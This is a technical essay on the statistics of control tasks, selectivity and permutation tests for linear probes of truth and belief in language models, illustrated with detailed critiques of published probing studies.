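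Treating a new sentence template as a demanding test of whether a probe has learned truth or just the wording would be the same mistake with truth datasets. In the running example, every proposition in the test set would also be in the training set with the same truth value, so a table of memorised propositions would get 100% of the real labels right, compared with 90% under a random split. Giving each proposition a random label would show how well the probe could exploit this overlap, which makes the control more useful here than before.

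Grouping by city also leaves some overlap, because the same countries still appear on both sides of the split. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what a shared, balanced feature can do. It describes a hypothetical brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two, so that trial order can't bias the comparison. The brain responds identically to A and B, but the measurement is 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second.

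If the researcher holds out a run in which A came first, two of the three training runs have A second. In training, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the test run, A measures 10 and B measures 20, and the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run the researcher holds out, so the accuracy is 0%. Keeping each run's trials together does not prevent this, because the order of trials is a feature that all runs share.

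When the data are split by city, country names could push a probe's accuracy below chance. If a country appears in 30 propositions, 15 of them true, a probe that predicted that country's more common label in the training set would be right about 36% of the time. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on each feature of the design by itself. For true/false statements, that means training a classifier on country names alone, with the real labels and the planned split, and checking that it scores about 50%.

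One could also split the data so that no country appears in both training and test. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), which probes for relations between pairs of words, does this for the words on both sides of a relation. This leaves some relations over- or under-represented in a given fold, so the study repeats the procedure several times to reduce the effect.

Splitting the data can discard more examples when the dataset consists of true and false statements. Suppose the experimenter sets aside a fifth of the countries, with their cities, for testing. "The city of Paris is in Japan" is usable only if France and Japan are on the same side of the split. A randomly chosen false country will be on the same side as a test city only about a fifth of the time, so most of the false statements about test cities must be discarded, and about 83% of the remaining test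 statements are true. The experimenter can avoid this by splitting the countries first and then choosing each false country from the same side as the city.

### Whether a grouped split makes the control unnecessary

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that a control task is unnecessary when the data split already rules out the memorisation it is meant to detect. They trained linear probes to read from a model's activations how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Memorising the count for each training word would therefore not help a probe on the test words.

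The argument is sound for memorised words, but it may not cover what a probe remembers about tokens. Language models break many words into several tokens, and when Datta and colleagues probed whole words, they allowed the same token to occur in different words. They reply that a new word is a new combination of tokens. But a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the tokens, so a probe that remembered the count for each token could add them up for a word it had never seen. Their separate experiment on single tokens avoids this problem because it kept each token in only one set.

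For truth data, the argument holds when no unit that helps predict the real labels appears on both sides of the split. Marks and Tegmark included each proposition only once and chose the false countries to match the true ones, so their plain city statements nearly meet this condition if the experimenter keeps each city's true and false statements on the same side. The argument fails if a dataset has several paraphrases of each claim and is split at random, or if a few countries appear mostly in true statements. Splits of this kind do not help against a confound that applies equally to new cities and new countries, such as a difference in wording between true and false statements, but random labels would not reveal it either.

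Even a researcher who accepts the argument can use random labels to test the split itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which trains probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, reports that random splits had inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model, because several examples came from each question. The new study puts all examples from a question on the same side of the split, and its code checks this. Such a check catches only the overlap that the programmer thought to look for, and the *KinyaMed* dataset passed two such checks. If its developers had given each phrase one random label and trained a classifier on those labels, any score well above chance on the held-out families would have shown that they overlapped with the training data.

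## Computing selectivity for a binary label

Selectivity is probe accuracy on the true/false labels minus probe accuracy on the random control labels. The control accuracy depends on which statements share a random label and on how the experimenter splits the data and chooses the layer. The two accuracies should therefore come from procedures that differ only in the labels, and a paper that reports selectivity should give enough detail for readers to check this.

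### The procedure

1. Fix the split, the token position, the layer and the type of probe. An experimenter who picks the layer by its test score must repeat that search in every control run, because the search alone raises the score.
2. Train the probe on the real labels. Record its test accuracy and AUROC, its penalty on large weights and the rule for ending training.
3. Choose the unit that will get one random label, and count the share $s$ of test statements whose unit also occurs in training. The ceiling follows from $s$.
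4. Label a random half of the units "true" and the rest "false", or use the real proportion if the classes are unbalanced. If the unit is the statement, do this separately in the training and test sets.
5. Train a new probe from scratch on the control labels, and score it against the control labels of the same test statements.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, about 20 times to estimate selectivity and at least 200 times for a p-value.
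7. Report the real score, the mean and standard deviation of the control scores, the number of runs, the unit and the ceiling.

Jiang gave the control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones, and used ten permutations across three training runs of each network. On parity tracking, a two-label task, the mean control accuracies were all between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which probes whether retrieved documents contain enough evidence to answer a question, reports a mean and standard deviation for each of 13 models. On its three-label task, control accuracy for Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.333 ± 0.012, compared with 0.88 on the real labels.

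*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) departs from step 5 by permuting only the training labels and testing on real labels. This shows whether the probe's success depends on the match between training labels and activations. But when activations cluster by truth, a single permutation can score near 0% or 100%, so the experimenter should not assume these scores follow the same distribution as those from an ordinary shuffle.

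Training a new probe each time matters because part of the variation comes from fitting the probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of whether probes can detect that a model has trained on a benchmark, used simulations to compare two ways of estimating chance variation. The intended false positive rate was 5%. Resampling the test items while keeping the fitted probe gave rates of 3.0% to 8.7%, while permuting the labels and refitting the probe gave rates of 2.0% to 2.5%.

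Hundreds of refits need not be slow. Braun uses ridge regression, which fits labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$ by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. With a single split, its test scores are

$$\hat u = X_{\text{test}}\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y = M y,$$

where $X$ holds the training activations and $y$ the training labels. The matrix $M$ does not depend on the labels, so the experimenter computes it once and multiplies it by each new set of labels. In the running example $M$ has 320 rows and 1,280 columns, and 200 control probes take about 82 million multiplications, well under a second on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut. Braun expects the two methods to rank layers similarly but lists this as something to check.

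### Whether to tune the penalty again

Keeping the real probe's penalty for the control task measures how well that probe can memorise, while tuning the penalty again tests the whole procedure, including the search. With grouped labels, tuning again will usually raise control accuracy and lower selectivity, because the search can choose a penalty that suits memorisation.

Computing a p-value requires retuning the penalty for each set of control labels, because the real score was obtained with a penalty chosen for the real labels. In both cases, tuning should use only training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose among eight penalties by cross-validation within the training folds, so the held-out questions did not influence the choice.

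The penalty can affect selectivity much more than accuracy. On Hewitt and Liang's grammatical dependency task, a weight decay of 0.1 lowered the hidden-layer probe's real accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5% and its control accuracy from 93.0% to 84.3%. Selectivity therefore rose from −0.7 to 6.2. Anyone comparing selectivities between papers needs to know the penalty used in each.

Early stopping can make the control probe's training accuracy understate its capacity. This common rule ends training when the loss on validation data stops improving. With a random label for each statement, that loss may never improve, and training would then stop almost immediately, before the probe has memorised anything. The experimenter can avoid this by training both probes for the same number of steps or, for logistic regression with a penalty, by training both until the weights stop changing.

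### Accuracy, AUROC and a rescaled version

Let $A$ be the accuracy on the real labels and $C_b$ the accuracy in control run $b$ of $B$. Then

$$S_{\text{acc}} = A - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} C_b, \qquad
S_{\text{AUROC}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{real}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\text{AUROC}_b .$$

With 160 true and 160 false test statements, the AUROC is computed over 25,600 true-false pairs, and each tie counts as half. In a control run, "true" and "false" refer to the random labels.

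AUROC is useful when the classes are unbalanced, since chance is 0.5 whatever the balance. It also does not depend on the probe's threshold. A probe that ranks every true statement above every false one has an AUROC of 1, even if its threshold is so low that it labels every statement true.

The two versions of selectivity are not interchangeable, because they have different ceilings. Suppose each proposition has one random label, and a probe gives high scores to statements it remembers as "true", low scores to those it remembers as "false", and middling scores to unfamiliar ones. A "true" statement can then fail to outscore a "false" one only if both are unfamiliar, and half of those pairs come out right by luck. The ceiling is therefore

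$$1 - \tfrac12(1-s)^2,$$

which is 0.98 for $s = 0.8$, whereas the ceiling on accuracy is 90%. If the real scores of true and false statements follow two normal curves of equal width, an accuracy of 97% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.996. Against a perfect memoriser, the same probe would have a selectivity of 7 points in accuracy but only 0.016 in AUROC.

One can also rescale each accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible score. For balanced labels this gives

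$$S_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{A-\frac12}{1-\frac12} - \frac{\bar C-\frac12}{\text{ceiling}-\frac12} = (2A-1) - \frac{2\bar C-1}{s},$$

where $\bar C$ is the mean control accuracy. The last term is the share of the possible gain from memorisation that the probe achieved. It is undefined for a separate label per statement, where $s=0$ and there is nothing to gain. It is also unreliable when $s$ is small. If only 5% of test statements had a familiar unit, an error of one percentage point in the control accuracy would change the rescaled value by 0.4.

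### One probe, three selectivities

Suppose a probe in the running example correctly predicts 97% of the real test labels under a random split by statement. The table gives its selectivity against three controls, first if it memorizes the label of every training unit, and then if it memorizes half of those labels and performs at chance on the rest.

| Unit that gets one random label | Control accuracy, all remembered | Selectivity | Control accuracy, half remembered | Selectivity |
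|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 50% | 47 | 50% | 47 |
| Proposition | 90% | 7 | 70% | 27 |
| City | 99.6% | −2.6 | 74.8% | 22.2 |

The selectivities in the third column differ only because the ceilings do. The activations, the probe and its 97% accuracy are the same in every row. Selectivity therefore doesn't measure how strongly a model encodes truth. If it did, the table would imply that this model encodes truth very well, slightly and not at all. Adding a third sentence template would lower the selectivity for propositions from 7 to about −1 without changing the model.

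Rescaling removes the effect of the ceilings, so selectivity is the same for propositions and cities, at −0.06 if the probe memorizes everything and 0.44 if it memorizes half. Rescaled selectivity still compares accuracy on truth with memorization of arbitrary labels, so it does not measure how strongly the model encodes truth either.

A probe can have a selectivity of 7 points even when there is good evidence against pure memorisation. About 64 of the 320 test statements express propositions absent from the training set. A probe with 97% accuracy makes about ten mistakes, so it must classify at least 54 of those 64 correctly, which memorising the training propositions could not explain. Reporting accuracy separately for the unfamiliar statements shows this without any random labels.

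The choice of control can also change how two probes compare in selectivity. On LLaMA, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, had a selectivity of 0.219 against fixed random labels for each position (the origin control) and 0.199 against real labels shuffled within positions. The corresponding figures for their Boolean expressions probe were 0.100 and 0.201. The GSM8K probe was therefore more than twice as selective as the Boolean probe under the origin control, but the two were about equally selective under the within-position shuffle.

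Selectivity can be compared between papers only if both use the same unit, split, metric and tuning rule. Otherwise, identical probes could have a selectivity of 47 points in one paper and 7 in the other.

### Sampling error

A single control run on 320 test statements has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points when each statement has its own label. The real accuracy is uncertain too, with a standard error of about 0.95 points at 97%. If $n$ is the number of test statements and $\sigma_C$ the standard deviation of the control runs, the standard error of selectivity is roughly

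$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{B}}.$$

This gives 3.0 points for one control run, 1.1 for 20 and 1.0 for 200. After about 20 runs, nearly all of the remaining error comes from the real score, and only more test statements can reduce it. For AUROC, the standard deviation on shuffled labels is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of true and false test statements. With 160 of each it is 0.032.

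These figures are too small when statements about the same city tend to be right or wrong together. If each city has $m$ test statements and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For example, a split by city might have 80 test cities, with four statements and one random label for each. A probe that recognises cities will give the same answer to all four statements, so $\rho = 1$ and the test set amounts to 80 independent guesses. The standard deviation of a control run is then 5.6 points instead of 2.8. With $\rho = 0.2$ it would be 3.5. The experimenter can allow for clustering in the real score by resampling whole cities when estimating its error.

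Small negative selectivities are often noise. Only one of Mehrafarin and Konstas's 50 main probes had negative selectivity against the origin control (−0.021, for Qwen on causal judgement). Its real AUROC was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across the five folds.

Error in the baseline can also overturn a result. Braun subtracted a baseline estimated by comparing two parts of a reference set, then repeated the estimate with different random splits. The baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation null. Accounting for this variation raised the paper's only nominally significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Averaging many runs makes the error in a random-label baseline small, but subtracting a single run leaves the same problem.

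### The permutation p-value

Selectivity measures the size of a gap, and a permutation test measures how often random labels would produce a score as high as the real one. If $b$ of the $B$ control scores are at least as high as the real score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real labelling. If the real labels were another random draw, the real score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that the more obvious formula, $b/B$, is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability but produces too many false positives. With 200 draws, the paper's formula for the error rate gives 5.5% at a threshold of 5%, and 0.5% at a threshold of 0.1%, which is five times the threshold.

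With 200 draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/201$, or about 0.005. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, say that such a value means only that "no null draw reached the observed value". They tested whether safety classifiers represent the harmful content of encoded prompts. One simple cipher reached the minimum p-value even though the classifier's underlying language model could not decode it at all. They attribute the score to surface features of the text.

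The floor on $p$ also matters when an experimenter tests many layers. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers and an overall level of 5%, a layer is significant only if $p \le 0.0016$. 200 draws cannot give a value that small, and at least 639 are needed. The estimate $b/B$ can pass this threshold with 200 draws because it can equal zero, but with independent layers it would produce a false positive about 15% of the time. Taking the best layer within every draw, as Zhang and colleagues do, leaves a single test, so no correction is needed.

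According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact only if the random labellings differ from one another and from the real one, among other conditions. With 1,600 statements, repeats hardly ever happen. But suppose a dataset has many wordings of only six propositions, three of them true. There are 20 ways to choose which three get the label "true". Swapping "true" and "false" everywhere leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the 20 labellings form ten pairs with equal accuracy. Even if the experimenter tried every labelling, the p-value could not fall below 0.1.

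The shuffle must also be able to produce the real labelling. Random labels for propositions can do this in the running example, because the real labels also give each proposition one truth value. Random labels for cities cannot, because under the real labels every city has both true and false statements. Applying the formula to city-level scores would give a number near 1 for a perfect memoriser, but that number would not be a valid p-value.

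Among valid shuffles, the unit that receives a random label determines what a small p-value rules out. A probe that has only memorised propositions gets 90% accuracy on the real labels. Its p-value is $1/201$ when each statement gets a separate random label, because 90% is 14 standard deviations above chance. When each proposition gets a random label, 90% is an ordinary score, so the p-value will usually be unremarkable. The probe with 97% accuracy would probably reach $1/201$ in both tests, even though its selectivity is 47 with statement labels and only 7 with proposition labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that results depended on the shuffle. For one classifier, 17 of 19 encodings passed an unrestricted permutation test, but only six still passed when they shuffled labels among prompts of similar length.

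In Python, scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.permutation_test_score* uses the formula with the added 1. It implements the first of two tests by Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, which asks whether a classifier has found real class structure. (The second keeps the labels and shuffles features within each class, to test whether the classifier relies on dependencies between features.)

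The function's "groups" argument is easy to misread. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the function shuffles labels within each group, whereas a grouped control gives each group one label. If the experimenter passes propositions as the groups, both statements in each group already have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing. Every control score then equals the real score, so selectivity is zero and the p-value is 1, however good the probe is. The function also passes the groups to the routine that splits the data, so someone who supplies cities only to keep each city's statements together will also restrict the shuffle to within each city.

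### Another meaning of selectivity

In research on truth probes, "selectivity" also has a meaning that involves no random labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, call a probe selective if it declines to label statements that are neither true nor false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names two invented places. They list Hewitt and Liang's control task as a similar concept because both are meant to show that a probe may be using something other than the property of interest.

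They measure selectivity differently, however. Each probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, and they score the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random predictions. This score combines accuracy on true and false statements with the ability to recognise statements that are neither, so it doesn't give a separate figure for selectivity. To include ordinary two-class probes, they added a procedure that labels a statement "neither" unless exactly one of "true" and "false" is plausible given the probe's scores on a separate calibration set.

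A probe can have high selectivity against shuffled labels without being selective about which statements it labels. On city statements in Llama-3-8B, a probe based on the difference between average activations separated true from false well, but it also confidently labelled most of the statements about invented places. Its accuracy on true and false statements could still give it a selectivity of nearly 50 points against shuffled labels, because that calculation leaves out statements on which the probe should abstain.

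## What published gaps between real and control accuracy show

Most published random-label controls on whole texts are for probes of properties related to truth, such as whether a character in a story believes a statement or whether a set of documents answers a question. These properties are not the same as truth, because a character can believe something false and documents can agree on a wrong answer. But the controls work the same way as they would for truth probes, so the results are a guide to what truth probes would give.

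### Beliefs of characters in stories

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) probed 12 language models on short stories from the BigToM dataset. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows the story. Logistic probes use the activation at the last token to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it.

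Probes predicted the truth more accurately than the character's belief. Accuracy on truth was 95% even for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Accuracy on the character's belief was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning on instructions or for chat raised accuracy for the smaller models by up to 29 points.

For the control, they randomly permuted the belief labels, then trained and tested new probes on them. They don't mention any grouping. Control accuracy was at chance for every model, so selectivity was about 30 points for Llama-2-13B and 10 for Pythia-12B. They write that Pythia's accuracy is too low "to allow for selectivity", but under this control that only means 60% is not far above 50%.

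Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes' success is not due to spurious correlations. The control can't support this conclusion, because a probe that relied entirely on a giveaway phrase would also have fallen to chance on random labels.

They then repeated the control after reducing the activations to the 100 or 1,000 directions in which they vary most. Accuracy was again at chance, as it must be for a probe of any capacity. The reduction was much more informative with the real labels, because the Llama probes kept most of their accuracy with far fewer weights, and a probe with few weights can't store many arbitrary labels.

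In the early layers, probes for the character's belief scored below 50% on the real labels. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and when they trained one model's probes for fewer than ten steps, accuracy returned to chance. The paired versions of each story could explain why overfitting lowered accuracy instead of leaving it at 50%. The statement about almond milk matches Noor's belief in one version and contradicts it in the other. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that memorizes the training label will get the test label wrong.

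Memorizing statements would instead raise accuracy on the truth labels, since the pitcher contains almond milk whether or not Noor saw the swap. Some of the 95% could therefore come from memorization, again if the split puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set. An experimenter could measure this by giving each combination of story and statement one random label, shared by both versions, but not by permuting the belief labels one at a time.

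Their steering experiment is better evidence that the models represent beliefs. They averaged the difference between activations on correct and incorrect beliefs, then added this average to the activations while the model answered. With this change, Llama-2-13B-chat answered correctly about both versions of a story 91% of the time, up from 47%.

### Beliefs in a cooperative game

*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) used a similar control on models that process both images and text. The models received four to eight frames of a game in which two agents use levers to hold gates open while a third walks through. The layout determines whether an agent can see the crossing. Each clip came with a statement that matched the agent's view, such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing", and its negation. Logistic probes predicted which of the two the model was processing.

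The paper trains a separate probe on each attention head, a component that produces a small part of a layer's output. It uses 222 scenarios, 75% for training and 25% for validation. For the control, it permutes the labels at random and retrains the probes. It describes no grouping of labels and does not say whether the two statements about a clip were always placed in the same set.

They ran this on statements about what the agent saw, what it should do next, and what it was in a position to know. Across three models, accuracy was 91.6% to 100% on the real labels and 47.4% to 52.0% on the permuted ones, and selectivity was at least 43 points. The table gives the percentages for statements about what the agent saw.

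| Model | Real accuracy, main results | Real accuracy, control experiment | Control accuracy | Reported selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 81.5 | 98.1 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-4 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 78.1 | 91.6 | 48.6 | 43.0 |

A fourth model, InternVL2.5, had an accuracy of 93.3% in the main results but does not appear in the control experiment.

The two columns of real accuracy differ by up to 17 points. The paper doesn't explain why, but possibly it is because the control experiment averages over a sample of heads. The accuracies from the main results would give selectivities of 33.9, 43.8 and 29.5. For Qwen2-VL, real accuracy averaged about 69% over all heads and reached 100% for the best head, while control accuracy should average 50% for any selection of heads made without looking at the control scores. An experimenter could add about 30 points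 to selectivity by leaving out the weaker heads.

Some control accuracies are slightly below 50%, which chance can explain. The validation set had at most about 220 activations, so the accuracy from a single shuffle has a standard deviation of at least 3.4 points. If every head used the same shuffle, averaging over heads would remove little of that noise.

Majumdar and colleagues also say that the control rules out spurious correlations, but another of their experiments tests this more directly. In the original data, some captions contained an extra clause about what the agent was unable to see, and the frames for matching and non-matching statements also differed. When they retrained the probes without these differences, the best head's accuracy stayed within two points of its original value. Probes that could use only the extra clause scored near chance. These results are good evidence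 that the original accuracy didn't depend on those two cues. The probes could still have used other cues in the wording, because the remaining difference between the two conditions was in the text. A classifier trained on the captions alone would test for such cues.

Selectivity also didn't predict whether a model uses what the probe finds. Majumdar and colleagues steered the models along the probes' directions, strongly one way and then the other, and counted how many answers changed. For one lever operator, the direction for what the agent saw changed 15% to 41% of the answers about what it saw. The direction for what the agent should do next changed no answers about what to do next in any of the four models, even though its probes had selectivities of 43.6 to 50.6 points.

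### Whether documents answer a question

*Knowing Before Answering* used three labels. For each of 2,391 questions, it assembled three sets of five documents. The first set contained an answer, the second did not, and the third contained two conflicting answers. It replaced the real names in the documents with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. A set that contains an answer therefore usually supports a statement that is false in the real world, so this label is less closely related to truth than it first appears.

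They trained a logistic classifier on the last token's activation and chose the layer using validation data. They used 70% of questions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all three sets for a question in the same split. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 for a model with 90 million parameters to 0.91 for two larger ones. For the control, they shuffled the class labels of individual examples. Control accuracy averaged 0.332 over 13 of the 16 models, with a standard deviation of 0.013.

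Nobody needed to run the control to get those two numbers. With three equally common classes, chance is 0.333, and on 1,435 test examples its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}{1435}} \approx 0.012.$$

The result shows that the evaluation code has no obvious leak. The paper also presents it as evidence that the classifier depends on meaningful labels and doesn't just separate arbitrary classes. But any classifier that scored well above 0.333 on the real labels would have produced a similar gap. Giving each question one random label would not have made the control more informative, because no question was in both the training and test sets.

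A baseline that kept the real labels was more useful. A logistic classifier trained on weighted word counts, without a language model, scored 0.356, so the presence of particular words can't explain an accuracy of 0.9. Relations between documents might still explain it, because the conflicting sets contain a document and a near copy with a different answer. A program that looked for repeated passages would probably find most of these sets, but a linear classifier on word counts can't, because the repeated words differ from question to question.

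To test robustness to wording, the study translated the documents of 60 examples into another language and back. Accuracy was still 0.83 and 0.80 in the two models tested, but two near copies would probably remain near copies after translation. The study also applied the classifiers to a dataset of natural examples, using only two classes. Accuracy was 0.84 to 0.92, but the F1 score averaged over classes was only 0.63 to 0.65. This large gap suggests that one class was much more common. If so, always choosing that class might have been nearly as accurate.

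### Controls for statement truth

Random labels are less common in work on true and false statements. Vicidomini swaps labels within minimal pairs and reports an average control AUROC of 0.588, which comes almost entirely from choosing the best layer. No published study appears to compare a truth probe with a control that gives one random label to each entity or each proposition. A possible exception is *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), which uses "linear controlled probes". It reports that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes the models' behaviour.

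Some researchers validate a probe by its accuracy alone. *How Context Shapes Truth* classifies statements using the difference between the average activations for true and false ones, and treats the method's reasonable accuracy as support for using such averages in its main analysis. Measuring selectivity against shuffled labels would not have strengthened that support.

The more common test is transfer, in which a probe trained on one set of statements classifies another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* notes that earlier studies had tested truth probes extensively on new topics and on logical transformations such as negation. It uses data from Bürger and colleagues, who combined true/false datasets by Azaria and Mitchell and by Marks and Tegmark. Transfer can partly replace a random-label control, but how much depends on what the training and test statements share.

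Memorised labels don't help a probe when the test topic is completely different from the training topic. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on plain and negated statements about cities, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish words and their English translations. The probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the two models that Garg compares, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same city statements scored 0.50. This gap of 46 to 49 points is about as large as a good selectivity against shuffled labels, but it is much stronger evidence because the wording classifier was trained on the real labels and could have scored well if the two datasets had shared a simple cue.

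A probe that has memorized its training statements will tend to mislabel their negations, because negating a statement reverses its label. Bao and colleagues tested four kinds of probe on such negations across six topics, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues think the failures occurred because the weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth.

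Some of the failures could also have happened because the probe memorised claims, and random labels could distinguish the two explanations. The experimenter would give each claim a random label in its plain form and the opposite label in its negated form, then train the probe on the plain forms and test it on the negated ones. A score far below 0.5 would mean the probe was recalling claims, while a score near 0.5 would mean recall was not the problem and the probe had probably picked up a feature whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

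Compound statements are a third case, and here memory helps. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe had AUROCs above 0.5. But the training data covered every fact in the compound statements, so a probe might have recalled the label of each part. Suppose that it scores a compound statement by adding up the remembered labels, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

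| Parts | Score | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | True | True |
| One true | 1 | False | True |
| Both false | 0 | False | False |

In both columns, every true statement scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1. The probe can do this without a representation of truth and without distinguishing "and" from "or".

A proposition-level control would be most useful here. The experimenter would assign a random label to each simple statement, derive the labels of the compound statements from those, and train the probe on the simple statements and test it on the compound ones. Nobody can predict the score, because it depends on whether the probe can detect both parts of a compound statement in its activation. If the control score were close to the score on the real labels, the transfer result would be weak evidence for a representation of truth.

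Bao and colleagues also report that the probes generalised well to questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams. This is better evidence than success on compound statements, because the questions mostly concern facts absent from the training statements. However, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain and negated factual statements can perform poorly in chat settings if its training statements had no chat formatting.

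### A model with random weights

Bao and colleagues also tested whether the probes themselves could have created a truth direction. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, took activations from layer 12 for statements about which class an animal belongs to, and trained probes on 70% of the statements. The table shows AUROCs on the other 30%.

| Probe | Random weights | Trained weights |
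|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Multi-layer network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference between averages | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The AUROC of 0.58 may be noise. With 50 true and 50 false test statements, for instance, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of 0.058.

Unlike randomising the labels, randomising the model's weights removes only what the model learned in training. The statements keep their real labels and the probe keeps its capacity. If the probe could reach an AUROC of 1.0 by memorising claims that recur in the test set, or by using a giveaway word, it might also have done well on the random model. Its failure there is therefore evidence against both explanations, whereas a score of 50% on shuffled labels would not be evidence against either.

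The evidence is limited because random weights may also make the words harder to recover. Li and colleagues' logistic probe for parts of speech became much less accurate when they reset GPT-2's weights, even though it only had to identify the word at its own position. A truth probe has to recover words from earlier in the sentence, and these may be hard to distinguish by the last token. Garg's wording classifier tests for giveaway words more directly because it takes the statements themselves as input. The comparison with random weights also covers only one dataset and one model, although Marks's experiment on LLaMA-2-13B supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, truth probes on a copy with shuffled weights did no better than chance.

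A large difference in accuracy between trained and random weights shows that the probe depends on something the model learned, but this need not be truth. Models also learn which text is probable, and a probe that detected probability would also score highly on the trained model and near chance on the random one. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 between the truth of their translation statements and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. They also trained probes on a dataset labelled by how likely the text was, and used the resulting directions to change how the model classified the translation statements. These directions worked surprisingly well, though less well than directions from truth probes.

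In the same experiments, Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression, the difference between averages, and a method that finds a direction without labels. The three had very similar accuracies on the translation statements, so their selectivities against shuffled labels would also have been similar. But the difference between averages had the strongest effect on the model's judgements in seven of eight conditions, often by a wide margin.

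### Which gaps add information

A gap adds information to the real accuracy only if the control score could have differed for another probe or model. By this standard, the gaps in all three studies of beliefs and documents show only how far accuracy is above chance. In all nine comparisons by Majumdar and colleagues, selectivity is within 2.6 points of accuracy minus 50%. For the 13 models in *Knowing Before Answering*, it is within 0.8 points of accuracy minus one third. Bortoletto and colleagues' control scores were also at chance. These controls are still useful for checking the evaluation code.

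A control with shared labels can change what a researcher does next. The blog post *Whack a mole with a broken hammer* describes probes on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as it processed about 4,000 simulated login sessions. The probes were used to predict which of six states a session was in, such as "logged in" or "locked". No session was in both the training and test sets, but the same phrasings recurred across sessions. Accuracy was highest at layer 4.

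For the control, the experimenters used random labels that depended only on a transcript's phrasing. They concluded that the early layers' high scores came partly from memorised templates, and moved the analysis to layer 18, where accuracy on the real labels was 88.6%. With labels drawn separately for each session, the probe would have scored at chance in the early layers and at layer 18, and they would have had no reason to move. The post doesn't report the control scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. High control accuracy in the early layers could also mean that phrasing is easy to read there, but phrasing does matter in this dataset. A classifier that used only the transcript's text got 76.9% of the states right, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common state.

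Their most convincing comparison used no random labels. It used cases in which the same events in a different order would have led to a different state. They calculated that no method that ignored order could exceed 60.4% accuracy on these cases, and the probe scored 80.8%. Shortcuts that ignore order, including untested ones, therefore can't explain the probe's score.

The gaps in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study of chain-of-thought reasoning are also informative, because their controls measured how much a probe could gain from an activation's position. So is Vicidomini's gap, because it accounts for the choice of layer. For statement truth, the transfer and random-weight tests add more than a shuffled-label gap would, because both keep the real labels and could have shown that a simpler explanation was enough.

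Hewitt and Liang's original gaps were also informative because they distinguished two probes that were almost equally accurate on the real tags. A similar comparison for truth would need a dataset in which propositions recur, with a random label assigned to each proposition. Two truth probes with the same real accuracy could then have different control accuracy, which would show that one is better at recalling claims.
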